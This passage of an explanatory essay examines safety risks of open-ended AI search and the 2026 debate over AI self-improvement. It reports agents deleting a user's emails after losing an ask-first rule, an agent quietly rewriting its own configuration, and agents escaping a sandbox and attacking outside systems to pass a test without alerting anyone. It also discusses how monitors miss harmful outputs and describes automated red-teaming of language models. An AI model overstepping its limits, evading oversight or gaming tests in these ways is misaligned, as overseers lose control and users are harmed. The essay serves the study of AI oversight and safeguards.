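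The formula estimates both risks from what the observer knows at time t, so it describes only dangers the observer could have foreseen. A molecule that looks safe at time t but turns out to be poisonous is a harder problem. Novelty doesn't have to bring more danger, since a system could keep writing novel poems without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a loss of alignment with human values.

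Two examples come from OpenClaw, software that lets an AI agent act on a user's behalf. One agent was supposed to ask before acting, but it lost this instruction when the software condensed its memory, and it began deleting the user's emails. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the resulting changes in its behaviour for two weeks. Neither agent was running an open-ended search, but the incidents show how a rule can disappear from a system that edits its own memory or instructions.

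Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. This is plausible when review capacity is fixed. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer who needs ten minutes for a familiar artifact and an hour for a novel one can check 48 familiar artifacts or eight novel ones. But a tool that halved both times would allow more speed or novelty at the same level of safety. Sheth and colleagues don't measure the trade-off, so it is better to treat it as a common constraint than as a law.

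### Safeguards and how far researchers have tested them

Many supporters of open-ended search accept that it has special risks. Clune says he has warned about them in several articles. Some of the proposed safeguards have much more evidence behind them than others.

The most familiar safeguard is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which programs can run without reaching other systems. It suits searches that only need to test code. National Law Review recounts a 2026 incident in which AI agents broke out of a developer's test environment, coordinated on a makeshift message board, and attacked outside systems to pass a test they expected to fail. No agent alerted a researcher, and the developer noticed only after one of the targets began tracking the attack. These agents were not part of an evolutionary search, but such a search could discover and select for the same kind of escape. A sandbox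 also offers no protection once someone takes a dangerous discovery out of it.

Human review can steer a search. Ecoffet and colleagues cite an experiment in which human choices made novelty search more efficient, but they leave open whether such choices would also make a search safer. The main difficulty is scale, since reviewing 1,000 programs a day at ten minutes each would take 21 people working full time.

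Sheth and colleagues therefore suggest hierarchical oversight, in which cheap automatic monitors check everything and pass doubtful cases to better reviewers. Suppose 100 artifacts in a million are harmful, and the monitor catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. People then have to review about 10,100 artifacts instead of a million, but five harmful ones get through. A search makes this worse over time, because the five missed artifacts stay in the archive and can have descendants that the monitor misses for the same reason. Sheth and colleagues propose overseers that keep adapting alongside the search, but they haven't tested any.

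Traceable lineages help after someone has found a problem. If the archive records every artifact's parent, developers can list all the descendants of a program that exploited a flaw in its evaluator. Deleting them all could discard real improvements, so it would be better to fix the evaluator and retest each one. Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine already keep these records. But the records don't reveal an exploit that nobody has noticed, and they show an artifact's ancestry more readily than the reasons for its behavior.

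A language model that judges how interesting an artifact is could also judge how harmful it is. Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could estimate both novelty and risk when no formal rule is available. If the search scores artifacts by interest minus twice the harm, one with interest 9 and harm 3 scores 3 and beats a harmless one with interest 2. A firm limit on harm would prevent this, but only if the judge recognised the harm. Language-model judges agreed poorly with people about new research ideas, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better with new dangers.

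Another proposal is a complexity budget, which limits how much an artifact can change in one step. Small changes are easier to review, but they add up. A program allowed to grow by 5% per generation can become more than 11 times as long in 50 generations. The budget would also need to limit the total change since the last thorough review.

Researchers have made more progress in using open-ended search to test other AI systems. Sheth and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues that searches for varied prompts that make a language model misbehave. Creativity is useful because developers can try to fix each surprising failure. But the search can miss attacks that exist. The model being attacked also stays the same during the search, so success doesn't show that the method could keep up with a system that keeps changing.

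Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments that need few resources and would test control more directly. In one, a novelty search has to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes the robot into a wall. The search must therefore predict which behaviours are dangerous without trying them. In a simulator, crashes do no damage and researchers can count them.

In another experiment, researchers could run a search for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random choices to see how far they diverge. They could also add a safeguard to half of the copies. If those copies produced fewer harmful results and just as many useful ones, that would be much better evidence that the safeguard works than an argument that it should.

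### The dispute over letting AI improve AI

In 2026 control became a political dispute, mainly over recursive self-improvement rather than open-ended search. The two sides often mean different things by "recursive self-improvement". According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some companies use the term for any AI feedback that helps improve a model, while others reserve it for fully autonomous improvement.

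Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, wants to forbid the autonomous kind. He told the Associated Press it was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He argues that research gets faster as AI does more of it, and that people will lose the ability to monitor or control the resulting systems. He thinks the companies are getting close, and cites Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does. In September Anthropic said that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, under human supervision.

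In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), Aguirre calls on Anthropic to stop working on recursive self-improvement immediately and to push for laws that would make its competitors stop too. He says most experts expect autonomous self-improvement to end in a loss of control, but the statement cites no survey of experts.

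Some politicians have made similar demands. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US congressman Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. In the UK, prime minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026).

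Dean W. Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, defends human-directed use in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, it plans and builds its successor autonomously. Ball sees plenty of evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. METR finds faster progress on well-specified tasks, but Ball suspects that people usually did the specifying.

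Ball thinks a ban on using AI to improve AI would sacrifice benefits in medicine and industry. It would also hamper safety work, because companies use AI to monitor other AI systems and to study how they work. But he agrees that handing control of AI development to AI is a bad idea, and he supports laws against it. He also wants the largest companies to have outside evaluators inside their development teams.

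Ball and Aguirre both oppose full autonomy, but they disagree about how close it is and whether regulators can stop it without also restricting the stages before it. Ball's distinction between weak and strong recursion is useful, but one could turn into the other as people hand over one decision after another. Weston and Foerster want to prevent this by building AI to work with researchers at every stage, from choosing problems to analysing errors.

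Open-ended search is hard to place on either side of this line. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code, but people chose its language model and its benchmarks. The published summary of Khanna's bill leaves unclear whether it would cover a system like this, which changes the code around a model but not the model itself. A system that also decided what was worth discovering would be much closer to strong recursion, and open-ended algorithms are supposed to automate that decision.

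Ball says people should actually be in control, not just in name. A person who approves 1,000 changes a day at 30 seconds each is formally in charge, but can't have understood many of them. Developers could test for control by secretly adding changes known to be harmful and counting how many the reviewers stop. If reviewers stop nine out of ten when the system proposes 20 changes a day, but only two when it proposes 1,000, the system is moving too fast for them to control at the higher rate.
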